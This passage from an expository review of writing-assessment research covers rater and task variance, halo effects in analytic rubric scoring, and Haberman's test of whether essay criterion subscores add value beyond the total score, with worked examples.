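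| Source of variance | Dutch letters, holistic | Dutch letters, checklist | Turkish essays, holistic | Turkish essays, analytic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 23% | 28% | 21% | 39% |
| Task | 6% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Person by task | 10% | 27% | 31% | 9% |
| Rater and task by rater | 35% | 8% | 16% | 22% |
| Person by rater, and residual | 26% | 37% | 29% | 30% |

The Turkish figures for raters are corrected here, because Sarı's paper almost certainly prints two of them the wrong way round. It gives the raters' general severity as 19.9% of the variance in the holistic scores and 9.8% in the analytic ones, and Sarı concludes that raters were less consistent in their severity when they scored holistically. But with those figures, the holistic percentages add up to 110 and the analytic ones to 90. Swapping the two makes both columns add up to 100 and reproduces the published dependability coefficients.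 It would also mean that severity varied more with the analytic scale.

For the Dutch letters, the better method depends on the purpose. With one task and one rater, the coefficient for ranking pupils is .39 for holistic scores and .30 for the checklist. For comparing pupils with a fixed standard, the coefficient is .23 for holistic scores and .28 for the checklist. The checklist reduced differences in rater severity, which don't affect a ranking, but it also increased the person-by-task variance, which makes a ranking less reliable.

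For the Turkish essays, analytic scoring had higher coefficients than holistic scoring, at .50 against .26 for ranking and .39 against .21 for a fixed standard. Extra raters can add little to holistic scoring. One essay with ten raters has a coefficient of .38 for ranking, while two essays with one rater have .40.

The contents of the analytic rubrics may explain why the person-by-task variance rose in one study and fell in the other. One item on the Dutch checklist was whether the pupil had mentioned the eight points already collected. A pupil who forgets that detail may well remember the important details in the next letter. The Turkish scale used the same five criteria for both essays and gave half of its points to grammar, vocabulary and mechanics, which probably vary less between essays than content does. If so, the important difference is between task-specific and general criteria,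 and neither study is good evidence about analytic scoring as such.

Much of the contrast may also be chance. The Turkish study had only 16 learners and two tasks, so a rough 95% interval for its person-by-task variance runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 for holistic scores and from 0.1 to 0.6 for analytic ones. Sarı also kept only essays that two other raters had both classified as high or low in quality, which tends to exaggerate differences between essays. The Dutch experiment had 34 pupils and also only two tasks.

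### How many tasks and raters are enough?

Researchers often aim for a coefficient of .70 or .80. These are some of the combinations that reach or come close to those targets, according to the studies' own estimates:

| Study | Work scored | Purpose | Tasks | Raters per task | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennan | Californian science tasks | Ranking | 9 | 1 | .80 |
| Brennan | Californian science tasks | Fixed standard | 10 | 1 | .80 |
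| Shavelson and colleagues | School mathematics tasks | Ranking | 15 | 1 | .80 |
| Shavelson and colleagues | Marine Corps riflemen's jobs | Ranking | 35 | 1 | .80 |
| Bouwer and colleagues (2015) | Personal stories only | Ranking | 3 | 3 | .70 |
| Bouwer and colleagues (2015) | Texts in four genres | Ranking | 12 | 2 | .70 |
| Bouwer and colleagues (2015) | Texts in six genres | Fixed standard | 24 | 3 | .70 |
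| Bouwer and colleagues (2023) | Persuasive letters, holistic or checklist | Fixed standard | 4 | 3 | .70 |
| Sarı | English learners' essays, analytic | Ranking | 2 | 2 | .75 |

Few examinations could ask a child for 24 texts. A coefficient depends on how much the people being scored differ from one another, so it is not always the best guide. Brennan suggests also looking at the likely size of the error in points. With three of the Californian tasks and one rater, a pupil whose true level is 2 on the scale from 0 to 4 would usually score between 1 and 3 (a 95% interval). Narrowing that range to 1.5–2.5 would take about twelve tasks.

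Comparing schools takes fewer tasks per pupil because errors in individual pupils' scores partly cancel out in the school's average. Shavelson and colleagues estimate that 100 pupils per school doing five tasks each would be enough to rank schools with a coefficient of about .80. Judging each school against a fixed standard would take about twelve tasks per pupil.

All these numbers are calculated from estimated variances, which are themselves uncertain. With two tasks, the estimate of how much tasks differ in difficulty depends on a single difference between two averages. Small samples can even produce negative estimates, although a true variance cannot be negative. In the study of 26 pupils, six of the fifteen estimates were negative, and the researchers set them to zero, as is standard. A zero in such a table may just mean that the study was too small to detect any variance from that source.

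Scoring procedures can also make rater error look smaller than it is. Many programmes call in a third rater when two scores differ by more than a point, so the final two scores rarely differ by that much. Brennan warns that this helps only if the third rater judges the work properly. A third rater who has seen the first two scores may move towards them.

Some researchers object to calling the person-by-task variance error because, as Bouwer and colleagues explain, they think writing ability always depends on context. In their view, a child who writes good letters and poor stories has a real pattern of skill. Winkes, in *Intraindividual variability in curriculum-based measurements of writing*, explored a similar idea with 345 Swiss primary-school children, asking whether fluctuations in a child's writing might be informative about the child's development. The theory can accommodate the objection.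 If a council only wants to know who writes good letters to councils, the person-by-task variance for that task belongs with the person variance, and the coefficient in the worked example rises from .40 to .65. The council then can't use the result to conclude who writes well in general.

The rubric is usually fixed in this sense too. Most studies use only one, so their coefficients don't reflect how much the results would change under another reasonable rubric. Brennan makes the same point about computer scoring. A computer would apply its scoring rules with perfect consistency, but different experts might design different rules.

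## Do raters judge each criterion separately?

Raters only partly separate the criteria. When one person scores an essay on several criteria, the scores resemble one another more than they would if a different person scored each criterion. Much of the resemblance reflects the writing itself, because people who write well in one way tend to write well in others. It is hard to tell how much of the rest comes from the rater.

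### True and illusory halo

The American psychologist Edward Thorndike named the halo effect in 1920. He had noticed that ratings of a man's intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were all strongly correlated, and to a similar degree, as if raters thought of each man as generally good or generally poor. *Procedures in employment psychology*, an early textbook, gives some of Thorndike's figures for one officer's ratings of 137 aviation cadets. Ratings for intelligence correlated at .64 with character, .58 with leadership and .51 with physique.

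A correlation of .51 between intelligence and physique looks suspicious. It is harder to know what correlation to expect between criteria for writing. A child who reads a lot may both argue and spell better, and researchers call this real connection true halo. Illusory halo is the part that the rater adds. *Detecting Illusory Halo Effects in Rater-Mediated Assessment* (Eckes and Jin, 2022) describes three ways it can arise. A rater may form a general impression and score everything to match. One striking feature, such as the nine people waiting at the library door, may influence the other scores. The rater may also be unclear about how the criteria differ.

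A high correlation between criterion scores can't show which kind of halo produced it. Let *R* be the share of variance in each criterion score that reflects real differences between texts, with the rest being error. Let ρ be the correlation between the two real qualities and *r* the correlation between the rater's errors on them. The correlation between the two scores is then

*R*ρ + (1 − *R*)*r*.

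If *R* is .5, the scores correlate at .60 whether the qualities correlate at .8 and the errors at .4, or the qualities correlate at .5 and the errors at .7.

Other simple measures have the same problem. *Beyond reliability*, a study of people who rate clinical performance, notes that there is no standard way to calculate halo and uses the spread of a rater's scores for one performance. A narrow spread may mean the rater failed to notice differences, or that there were few to notice. Eckes and Jin quote a 1993 review by Murphy, Jako and Anhalt, which concluded that separating true from illusory halo was impossible in most field settings.

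An experiment could have a different person score each criterion. The errors should then be unrelated, and the term (1 − *R*)*r* should disappear from the formula. The scores would then correlate at .40 if the qualities correlate at .8, and at .25 if they correlate at .5.

### One criterion each, or all four

Lai, Wolfe and Vickers (2012), in *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring*, ran this experiment at the testing company Pearson. Six groups of 40 raters scored 2,000 responses to an expository writing task for seventh-graders, using scales from 0 to 3. Four groups scored a single criterion each: idea development, organisation, voice or conventions (such as spelling and punctuation). The fifth group scored all four criteria, and the sixth gave one holistic score. Two randomly chosen raters from each group scored every essay, and the researchers added their scores together.

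The correlations between criteria were higher when the same raters scored all four:

| Pair of criteria | Different raters for each criterion | Same raters for all four |
|---|---|---|
| Development and organisation | .56 | .73 |
| Development and voice | .59 | .71 |
| Organisation and voice | .63 | .75 |
| Development and conventions | .42 | .55 |
| Organisation and conventions | .52 | .65 |
| Voice and conventions | .50 | .62 |

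Lai and colleagues conclude that halo may have inflated the correlations by as much as 16–24%. These percentages are the differences between the higher and lower correlations, divided by the higher ones. Inflation is usually measured relative to the original, lower figure, which gives a range of about 19–31%.

The four-criterion raters' development scores correlated at .73 with their own organisation scores, but at only .61 with the specialists' development scores. Their organisation scores therefore predicted their development scores better than the specialists' development scores did.

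The four-criterion raters also agreed less with each other about each criterion. Scores from two of them correlated at .39 to .49, compared with .47 to .55 for two specialists. Random error lowers correlations, so the less consistent raters should have produced lower correlations between criteria, but theirs were higher. The usual correction for random error divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. Here, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of two raters' combined score on each criterion. The correction then raises the correlation between development and organisation from .56 to .84 for the specialists and from .73 to 1.17 for the four-criterion raters. A correlation can't exceed 1. The correction assumes that errors on different criteria are unrelated, so the impossible result is good evidence that the four-criterion raters' errors were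 related.

If the specialists' corrected figures reflect how closely the qualities are actually related, the four-criterion raters' errors on any two criteria correlated at about .45. Averaging one of these raters' four scores would then leave about 60% of the error variance of a single score, compared with 25% if the errors were unrelated.

Differences in rater severity, rather than a halo effect, may explain some of this. Each essay went to a random pair of raters. In the four-criterion group, a harsh pair would lower all four of an essay's scores and a lenient pair would raise them, which would increase the correlations for that group but not for the specialists.

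The researchers did not assign raters to groups at random, either. Each group worked at only one of two scoring centres, and 85% of the raters who scored development alone were under 60, compared with 40% of those who scored all four criteria. It's not obvious why age would matter, and the groups had similar rates of exact agreement, but random assignment would also have guarded against differences that nobody checked.

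### How many qualities did the raters distinguish?

Even the specialists' scores correlated quite strongly. To find out how many distinct qualities these scores measured, Lai and colleagues combined them with the holistic scores and fitted models with one, two, four or five underlying factors. These models estimate how closely the qualities would correlate without random error.

A model with a separate factor for each criterion fitted best on two of the three statistical tests, but a single-factor model did slightly better on the third, which penalises complicated models more heavily. In the model with separate factors, organisation and voice correlated at .99, development and voice at .87, and development and organisation at .82. Lai and colleagues chose a two-factor model, with one factor for conventions and another for all the other criteria. These factors still correlated at .85, so the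 researchers say that raters can distinguish two qualities "at best".

This conclusion depends on how high a correlation has to be before two qualities count as one. There is no point in separating organisation from voice when they correlate at .99, but at .82, about a third of the variance in development is not shared with organisation, which could matter to a teacher. Whether such scores are worth reporting also depends on their reliability, which a later section discusses. The result comes from one task and one rubric, and voice and organisation might be less correlated in stories than in expository essays.

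In another set of models, each score depended on a factor for its criterion and a factor for the way the raters worked, either scoring one criterion or scoring all four. Adding the factors for ways of working greatly improved the fit. Halo would produce such a factor in the scores of raters who scored all four criteria. It is more puzzling that the specialists' scores also had a large shared factor, with about twice the variance of any criterion factor, because no specialist had scored more than one criterion. The two shared factors correlated at .91.

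Lai and colleagues found this odd. They suggest that scores from several raters of the same text may be related in ways the model doesn't account for, and that someone scoring only one criterion might still be influenced by other aspects of the writing. A simpler possibility is that both factors mostly measured the essays' overall quality. A good essay tends to get high scores on every criterion from any rater, and the model has no separate factor for general quality. If so, the size of the shared factor for the four-criterion raters is weak evidence about illusory halo, and the table of correlations is better evidence.

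### Looking for halo in ordinary scores

Few examination boards could hire separate groups of raters just to measure halo. Many instead use Rasch models, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, to look for it in scores they already have. For each step on the scale, such as from 2 to 3, a common version of the model says that

ln(probability of the higher score / probability of the lower score) = writer's ability − criterion's difficulty − rater's severity − difficulty of the step.

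The model uses the estimates to calculate an expected score for each combination of writer, rater and criterion. The residual is the difference between the actual and expected scores. Analysts divide each squared residual by the variance that the model predicts, then average the results for each rater. The average should be about 1.

A halo rater's average squared standardized residual can be above or below 1. Suppose a rater gives a text 3 on all four criteria, and the model predicts a variance of 0.5 for each score. If the criteria are equally difficult, the expected scores might all be 3. Every residual is then zero and so is the average, which means the scores are suspiciously regular. If the criteria differ in difficulty, the expected scores might be 4, 3.5, 2.5 and 2. The same four 3s then give an average of 1.25, which means the scores are more erratic than expected, and an analyst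 who looks only for low values would miss this rater.

In *A mixture Rasch facets model for rater's illusory halo effects*, Jin and Chiu (2022) tried to solve this problem by sorting raters into two classes. Normal raters treat some criteria as harder than others, while halo raters treat them all as equally hard. The model estimates each rater's probability of being a halo rater. In simulations it classified more than 99% of raters correctly, but the simulated halo raters behaved just as the model assumes.

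Eckes and Jin applied the model to two sets of scores from TestDaF, a German language exam for international students. In one set, 18 raters had scored 307 writers on three criteria, and only one rater had a fairly high probability of halo (74%). In the other, 12 raters had scored 206 writers on nine criteria, and three had probabilities of 95% or more. Yet the halo model did not fit either set better than an ordinary Rasch model. Eckes and Jin suggest that small workloads may have hidden the effect, since most raters had scored only a few dozen essays. The criteria also differed little in difficulty, which makes the two classes hard to tell apart.

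Correcting for halo changed writers' ranks by only about one place on average, so the correction would hardly matter to a university that uses only the ranking. It could matter much more to a student who wants to know what to work on.

These estimates depend heavily on the model's definition of halo. A rater might form an overall impression, give that score for ideas, organisation and wording, and always take off a point for mechanics. This rater never judges the criteria separately, but the model would not flag the pattern because mechanics comes out as harder than the rest. The model also gives each writer a single ability, so it treats a real contrast between a child's good ideas and poor spelling as random error. A low probability of halo therefore doesn't show that a rater judged each criterion on its merits. Rating time may provide some independent evidence, and *Does Rating Time Predict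 Illusory Halo?* (2026) adds the times recorded in on-screen marking to the analysis.

### The order of the criteria

A rater who has just given a 4 for content may be inclined to give another 4 for organisation. Kim (2020) tested whether changing the order of the criteria would reduce this tendency. Eleven newly trained raters in South Korea scored 30 essays by Asian learners of English three times. They scored content, organisation, vocabulary and language use in that order in one session, in reverse order in another, and in random order in a third. The screen showed one criterion at a time, and raters could not go back to change a score.

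The order made little difference:

| Measure | Standard order | Reverse order | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between criteria | .76 | .79 | .74 |
| Average variance of the scores a rater gave one essay | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Raters whose scores looked too regular | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Kim concludes that random order slightly reduced halo, mainly because the criteria differed more clearly in average difficulty. The correlations support this conclusion, but scores within an essay varied more in the standard order, which suggests the opposite. Two raters gave suspiciously regular scores in every session, so their habits probably mattered more than the order did.

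The scores collected to prepare for Kim's experiment show a much larger contrast. Four experienced teachers had scored the essays on one criterion per session, with at least a week between sessions. Their scores for different criteria correlated at only about .40 on average, and the variance of their scores within an essay was 2.3, more than three times the new raters' figures. The teachers' experience could explain much of the gap, so the comparison is not a fair test of separate sessions. Still, it suggests that raters can distinguish between criteria much more sharply than the new raters did.

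### Rubrics with the same levels for every criterion

The rubric itself can also make scores look alike. Humphry and Heldsinger (2014), in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*, studied a Western Australian writing test taken by about 87,000 pupils a year. Pupils' total scores clustered around 9, 18 and 27, which are the totals for pupils with the same score of 1, 2 or 3 on all nine criteria. One of the nine was an overall judgement. About 55% of pupils had the same score on at least seven criteria. The same pupils' reading and mathematics scores did not cluster in this way.

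The researchers first suspected that the overall judgement was influencing the other scores. In a trial with 27 raters and 632 scripts, they had a different person score each criterion without seeing anyone else's scores, but the apparent halo effect remained.

They then found that some of the descriptions overlapped. To reach level 2 for form, a pupil had to write a story with a beginning and a complication. Any such story would almost automatically have "two or more connected ideas", which was level 2 for text organisation. Rewriting the descriptions to remove the overlap helped only modestly.

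Humphry and Heldsinger eventually attributed the clusters to the number of levels. Seven of the nine criteria ran from 0 to 7, though there was no particular reason for each quality to have the same number of recognisable stages. If a scale has more levels than raters can tell apart, they may choose one based on their overall impression. For a new rubric, test developers compared about 100 scripts and gave each criterion as many levels as they could distinguish. Vocabulary ran from 0 to 6, but paragraphing only from 0 to 2. The clusters, which had appeared for five years in a row, were absent for the next three years.

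This is good evidence that the new rubric spread out the totals, but weaker evidence that raters began to judge the criteria separately. A rater could form only an overall impression and convert it into nine scores. If all nine scores change from 2 to 3 at the same point, a slightly better impression raises the total from 18 to 27. If they change at different points, the total rises gradually, even though the rater still judges only the overall impression. The new rubric also had different criteria and descriptions, so the number of levels may not have been the only cause of the improvement.

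The other results are similarly limited. Scores from the new rubric correlated at .92 with a ranking based on comparing scripts in pairs, which supports the total scores but not the scores on separate criteria. The rubric's internal reliability fell only from .96 to .94. By the Spearman–Brown formula, this means the average correlation between criteria fell from roughly .73 to .61. Some of that drop may be due to a difference in the pupils, because the earlier figures included an older year group and a wider range of ages raises the correlations.

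The trial with separate raters doesn't rule out general impressions, although Humphry and Heldsinger think it does. Nine people who each score one criterion can still form similar impressions of the whole story. Dividing the criteria among raters would not by itself remove this shared halo.

### What can be done about it?

Having each rater score only one criterion has the strongest evidence behind it, but it takes many more readings. Lai and colleagues needed 4,000 readings for two people to score all four criteria on every essay, and 16,000 for two specialists to score each criterion. Scoring one criterion is quicker than scoring four, but the specialist still has to read the essay.

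Having several people score every criterion may be better than assigning one specialist to each. If an essay gets four readings and is scored on four criteria, each criterion score would have a reliability of about .51 with one specialist and .76 with the average of four raters, based on the Pearson figures. But averaging would not remove any halo effect the raters share.

A single rater can instead score every text on one criterion before starting on the next, as Kim's experienced teachers did. *The development and psychometric properties of a measure*, a study of admissions to an occupational therapy course, cites research showing that this method reduces halo. It needs no extra staff, but the rater must reread each text several times. A teacher with 30 library letters could probably do this for two criteria but not for ten.

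Changing the order of criteria takes almost no effort in on-screen marking, but it is unlikely to help much. Changing the number of levels requires studying real scripts, rewriting the rubric and training raters to use it. This is probably worth doing for a large test if the total scores are bunching together. Removing overlapping descriptions makes sense whether or not it reduces halo.

Training is the hardest remedy to judge. The Pearson raters had to pass a qualifying test and Kim's new raters practised on sample essays, so training doesn't eliminate halo. But neither study had an untrained group, and halo might have been worse without training. *Procedures in employment psychology* had already argued that the average rater would not overcome this bias without help from the scale. Eckes and Jin suggest checking the scores of raters whom their model flags and using the results in retraining,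 which would at least focus it on the raters who seem to need it.

An examination board can also stop asking for separate scores. The digital TestDaF, introduced in autumn 2021, uses a holistic rubric, which Eckes and Jin say minimises halo by design. When raters give only one score, their general impression can't distort separate scores for each criterion, but students lose the separate feedback.

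## When does a criterion score add anything to the total?

A criterion score adds something to the total if it measures a person's skill on that criterion more accurately than the total does. A subscore is a score for one part of an assessment, such as a criterion in a rubric or the science questions in a general test. Most of the subscores that researchers have checked don't add anything, because they contain too much error or overlap too much with the rest of the assessment. Mechanics is the clearest exception for essays.

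### Haberman's test

A total can measure spelling better than a spelling score does. Suppose a child gets 2 out of 5 for mechanics on the library letter and high scores for everything else. The 2 comes from one quick judgement, and a different rater might have given a 3. The total draws on more judgements, and children who write well in general usually spell well too. Which score is the better guide to spelling depends on how much error the mechanics score contains and how closely spelling is related to everything else in the total.

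In *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, Haberman (2008) recommends reporting a subscore only if the observed subscore gives a more accurate estimate of the person's true subscore than the observed total does. The true subscore is the average the person would get over endless repetitions with equivalent questions or raters.

Sinharay, Puhan and Haberman (2011), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Subscores*, illustrate this with an imaginary candidate, Mary, who takes a test for future primary-school teachers. She gets 12 out of 30 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, and 75 in total, where the average is 78.6. Both estimates of her true mathematics score start from the average and move part of the way towards her result:

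from the subscore: 19.4 + 0.85 × (12 − 19.4) = 13.1

from the total: 19.4 + 0.31 × (75 − 78.6) = 18.3

The multipliers depend on how well each score predicts true mathematics scores, and 0.85 is simply the reliability of the mathematics subscore.

To find out which estimate is better across all candidates, Haberman uses the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE). Without any scores, the best guess for every candidate would be the average, and PRMSE is the share of that guess's error that an estimate removes:

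PRMSE = (mean squared error of the average − mean squared error of the estimate) / mean squared error of the average.

It runs from 0, for an estimate no better than the average, to 1, for a perfect one. For a straight-line estimate, it equals the squared correlation between the score used and the true subscore. The squared correlation between an observed subscore and its own true subscore is the subscore's reliability. The total is one step further away, since it measures the true total with some error and the true total is only partly related to the true subscore. So

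PRMSE of the subscore = reliability of the subscore

PRMSE of the total = reliability of the total × (correlation between true subscore and true total)².

Suppose a subscore has a reliability of .65 and the total has a reliability of .85. If the true subscore and the true total correlate at .95, the total predicts the true subscore better than the observed subscore does (.85 × .95² = .77, compared with .65). If they correlate at .80, the subscore is the better predictor (.65, compared with .54). The two predict equally well at a correlation of about .87. If more raters or questions raised the subscore's reliability to .75 and the total's stayed the same, the subscore would be the better predictor at any correlation below about .94.

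### How often do subscores pass?

Mary's test had 30 questions in each of four subjects, but only the mathematics score predicted true scores in its own subject better than the total score did, with a PRMSE of .85 against .76. The science score had a reliability of .72, and the total predicted true science scores better, at .79.

This result is typical. In *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, Sinharay (2010) applied Haberman's test to real and simulated data. Of 25 real tests, 16 had no subscore that passed, and in the other nine only some did. To pass in the simulations, a subscore needed roughly 20 questions and a correlation below about .85 with the other subscores, after correction for random error.

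Many subscores fail because the test's designers never meant to measure separate skills. Sinharay and colleagues explain that testing companies often add subscores to an existing test because clients ask for more diagnostic information. Even when designers carefully plan a test to measure separate skills, its scores may not distinguish them. Experts identified seven areas of performance for iSkills, an ETS test of computer and information skills, but the results showed only one underlying factor, so ETS reports only an overall score.

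Having many questions doesn't guarantee that a subscore adds anything to the total. In a reading test for fifth-graders, a vocabulary subscore based on 55 questions had a reliability of .85, but the total still did better, at .87. The total included only 18 other questions, so it was nearly the same measure with a little more evidence.

Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore's Value*, offer a shortcut. They divide the subscore's PRMSE by the total's and call the result the value added ratio, so a subscore passes if the ratio is above 1. From simulations, they derived the approximation

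value added ratio = 1.15 + 0.51*r*₁ − 0.67*r*₂,

where *r*₁ is the subscore's reliability and *r*₂ is its corrected correlation with the rest of the test. By this equation, a subscore with a reliability of .65 passes only if *r*₂ is below about .72, while one with a reliability of .85 passes if *r*₂ is below about .87.

The equation is useful for planning but less dependable near the cut-off. Feinberg and Wainer report that, for twelve subscores from two medical and public health exams, it always led to the same decision as Haberman's method. But their table rounds the ratios to one decimal place, which hides two disagreements. On the public health exam, two subscores have ratios of about 1.05 and 1.03 by Haberman's method but only 0.99 and 0.98 by the equation. Sinharay, Haberman and Boughton replied critically in *Too Simple to Be Useful* (2015). Once the data have been collected, the full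 calculation takes little more work than the equation.

### Criteria for essays

The same test applies to rubric criteria, but the rule about 20 questions doesn't apply directly, because a criterion score is usually a single judgement by one or two raters. Lee, Gentile and Kantor (2008), in *Analytic Scoring of TOEFL® CBT Essays*, collected scores suitable for this test on 930 essays from the TOEFL, an exam for people who speak English as a second language. Half of the essays were on whether history matters more than science, and half on children who spend a lot of time on sports. Each essay received two ratings on each of six criteria. Most raters scored either development and organisation or the four language criteria, and a few scored all six.

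The averages of two ratings were quite reliable, at .81 to .91. But the criteria overlapped heavily, with true correlations from .78 to .99. Lee and colleagues did not use Haberman's test, but their published variances are enough to calculate it, with the total as a plain sum of the six scores. The higher PRMSE in each pair is in bold:

| Criterion | History essays: criterion score | History essays: total | Sports essays: criterion score | Sports essays: total |
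|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | .88 | **.89** | .86 | **.90** |
| Organisation | .82 | **.89** | .82 | **.87** |
| Vocabulary | .91 | **.92** | **.90** | .89 |
| Sentence variety | .89 | **.92** | .89 | **.91** |
| Grammar and usage | .85 | **.89** | .87 | **.88** |
| Mechanics | **.83** | .77 | **.84** | .81 |

Mechanics is the only criterion that passes on both topics, even though it is one of the less reliable ones. Organisation is about as reliable but fails because the rest of the total already predicts it so well. Lee and colleagues used other methods and similarly concluded that a separate mechanics score is clearly justified, while the case for the others is less certain.

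Some of the margins are tiny, and vocabulary may have passed on the sports essays by luck. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) points out that Haberman's method ignores sampling variability. *Added Value of Subscores and Hypothesis Testing* (Sinharay, 2019) shows how standard statistical tests can help account for it.

Lai and colleagues collected scores from specialists who each judged one criterion, and those scores support the same conclusion. If each criterion had a reliability of about .67, conventions would narrowly pass (.67 against .64), and development, organisation and voice would fail.

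Lee and colleagues attribute much of the overlap to essay length. On the history topic, development scores correlated at .88 with the number of words. The correlation between development and organisation was .84, but it fell to .39 after adjusting for length. Part of the effect of length came from the scoring rules, which required raters to give the lowest score on every criterion to any essay shorter than about 90 words. The adjustment probably also removes some real differences in quality, since a student who writes fluently has more room to develop an argument. Criteria might therefore be more useful if all the essays were about the same length, but these data don't show how many would then add anything to the total.

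A criterion score that adds nothing to the total for the group as a whole could still matter for a few students. Lee and colleagues looked for essays whose six scores were more uneven than a single underlying ability would predict, and found that 13% of essays on one topic and 11% on the other fit this description. Fourteen of the history essays were long and well developed but had weak mechanics. They averaged 5.3 out of 6 for development and 2.6 out of 5 for mechanics. Their average on a separate holistic score was 5.2 out of 6, which did not reflect the weak mechanics.

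But an essay's scores can also be uneven by chance, and choosing the essays with the most uneven scores tends to select those with the largest scoring errors. Having two new raters score the 14 essays could have shown how many really had weak mechanics.

Each student wrote only one essay, so "true" in this study means the score unlimited raters would give that essay, not how well the student writes in general. *Automated Trait Scores for TOEFL Writing Tasks* applied a stricter test to scores from e-rater, ETS's essay-scoring program. It predicted a criterion score on one task from either the same criterion's score on another task or the overall e-rater score on that other task. The results supported reporting the separate scores, which suggests that some differences between criteria carry over from one task to another.

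### How halo can make a subscore look reliable

Suppose raters can't distinguish a letter's organisation from its general quality, so they score organisation by their overall impression. Careful raters often form similar impressions, so their organisation scores might correlate at .80. The scores would be reliable, but only as another measure of general quality. A school that checked only agreement between raters would mistakenly think it had a good measure of organisation.

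Haberman's test would detect this. The true organisation score would correlate perfectly with true general quality, so the total's PRMSE would equal its reliability, which is normally higher than the reliability of a single part.

The test can go wrong if the reliability figure comes from a single rater's consistency. For example, one rater might answer ten yes/no questions about organisation and another ten about mechanics, with both ticking more boxes for letters they like. Suppose general quality has a variance of 1, each rater's private liking for particular letters has a variance of 1, and the remaining error in each subscore has a variance of 0.25. Each rater's ten answers agree well with one another, so an analysis of internal consistency counts the private liking as real skill and gives a reliability of 2/2.25, or .89. The total's PRMSE is only .69, so both subscores pass easily.

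A second rater for each criterion would reveal the mistake. Different raters would agree only on general quality, so the reliability of each subscore would be 1/2.25, or .44. The total's PRMSE would be .62, and both subscores would fail the test. Reliability figures for this test should therefore come from different raters, preferably from different tasks as well.

When the same person scores every criterion, halo can inflate the corrected correlations between criteria, sometimes above 1, as happened with Lai and colleagues' scores. Sinharay and colleagues treat such values as a sign that the subscores add nothing. That is reasonable for the existing scores, but raters who separated the criteria better might produce useful subscores.

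### Borrowing strength from the total

If a subscore is informative but unreliable, combining it with the total may work better than choosing between them. This is the idea behind augmented subscores, which Howard Wainer and colleagues developed. An augmented mechanics score would use the mechanics score together with the scores for ideas, organisation and wording, and give more weight to those most closely related to mechanics. Haberman's simpler version uses just the subscore and the total. For Mary's mathematics score, it gives

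19.4 + 0.62 × (12 − 19.4) + 0.11 × (75 − 78.6) = 14.4,

which is between the two earlier estimates of 13.1 and 18.3.

On Mary's test, this combination was more accurate than either score alone in all four subjects:

| Subject | PRMSE of the subscore | PRMSE of the total | PRMSE of the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language arts | .71 | .72 | .80 |
| Mathematics | .85 | .76 | .87 |
| Social studies | .67 | .74 | .79 |
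| Science | .72 | .79 | .83 |

Fully augmented subscores did almost exactly as well as the simpler version. Sinharay also found that augmented subscores passed more often than ordinary ones.

Augmented scores are hard to explain to the people who receive them. A child's mechanics score would go up because the letter had good ideas. A rater with a halo bias does the same thing, but the formula takes its weights from data on how closely the skills are related. This reduces error on average, but it also makes each person's scores look more alike across criteria. Fluent writers with weak mechanics, for whom a separate score matters most, would seem better at mechanics than they are. Augmentation also can't create a distinction that the original scores lack. If two criteria measure the same thing, their augmented scores will both be close to the total.

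### Could the feedback help anyway?

Sinharay and colleagues argue that unreliable subscores will give the right advice to some learners and the wrong advice to many others. This answers an objection teachers may raise, that they don't need precise measurements to tell a child what to work on, and that "your mechanics are weak" seems more useful than "12 out of 20".

They show how often this can happen by splitting the mathematics and science questions from Mary's test into three roughly equivalent short tests with ten questions per subject. On the first test, 6,035 candidates scored in about the bottom quarter in science. Of these, 34% scored above that range on the second test and 49% did on the third. The 6,035 included 384 candidates who looked strong in mathematics on the first test, but only 68% of those 384 did better in mathematics than in science on each of the other two. Among 373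 candidates with the opposite pattern, about half did better in science. The mathematics questions were easier on average, which partly explains why the first pattern recurred more often.

Even a subscore that passes Haberman's test can be a poor guide to relative strengths. To tell a child that mechanics is a weak point, a teacher needs to know how the mechanics score differs from what the total would predict. For the TOEFL history essays, the published variances imply that this difference has a reliability of about .53 for mechanics and .31 for organisation. Rating error would therefore account for nearly half of the variation in apparent strengths and weaknesses in mechanics, and more than two-thirds in organisation. Haberman (2008) shows in *Subscores and Validity* that this reliability also limits how much a subscore can improve on the total as a predictor of other outcomes, such as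 later grades.

Jiang and Raymond (2018), in *The Use of Multivariate Generalizability Theory to Evaluate the Quality of Subscores*, found a similar problem with profiles, the patterns of each person's subscores. They used an index that estimates how much of the variation within people's profiles is real. It averaged .63 across 108 simulated conditions, and was only in the .50s, .60s or .70s in many conditions where subscores passed Haberman's test.

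Jiang and Raymond also show that the test can miss a useful difference between groups. Suppose two skills correlate at .90 and half of the learners then receive teaching that raises one skill by half a standard deviation. The correlation falls only to about .87, so a method based on correlations would barely detect the change. A school comparing two ways of teaching punctuation might want a separate mechanics score even if it wouldn't report one for each child. The school would still have to check whether the average mechanics score adds anything to the average total, because Sinharay and colleagues warn that average subscores don't always do so.

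The teachers' argument is stronger when the feedback is about a text rather than a person. The library letter misspells "library" and leaves out two apostrophes, and the child can fix these mistakes whether or not mechanics is a lasting weakness. Haberman's test is less relevant here because nobody is trying to predict the child's next letter. But a 2 for mechanics wouldn't help the child much unless the mistakes were also marked.

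The harm that bad advice could do also matters. A child who practises apostrophes unnecessarily loses perhaps half an hour, while a trainee teacher who takes the wrong remedial course may lose a term. Reporting subscores as labels such as "weak" doesn't remove the risk of bad advice. In *A Note on the Use of Categorical Subscores*, Gorney and Sinharay tested a proposal to report subscores as categories for use in teaching, and found that the categories were often inaccurate or changed from one version of a test to another.

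To show that criterion scores help, researchers would need evidence that learners improve because of the scores themselves. Teacher and student satisfaction is not enough, since a convincing but wrong diagnosis could also satisfy them. Better overall writing is not enough either, because learners might improve just from having the criteria named, which could draw their attention to them.

In 2011, Sinharay and colleagues found little evidence on whether feedback from subscores improves later performance. A good experiment could test this by randomly assigning learners to get only a total, a total with their own criterion scores, or a total with the criterion scores of another learner who had the same total. Everyone would then write something new, and raters who didn't know who was in which group would score it. If learners who had seen their own scores improved most on their weak criteria,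 those scores would have carried useful information. If another learner's scores worked just as well, a list of the criteria would probably have been enough. The researchers would have to tell the third group afterwards that the scores weren't theirs, so the experiment would suit practice essays better than real examinations.

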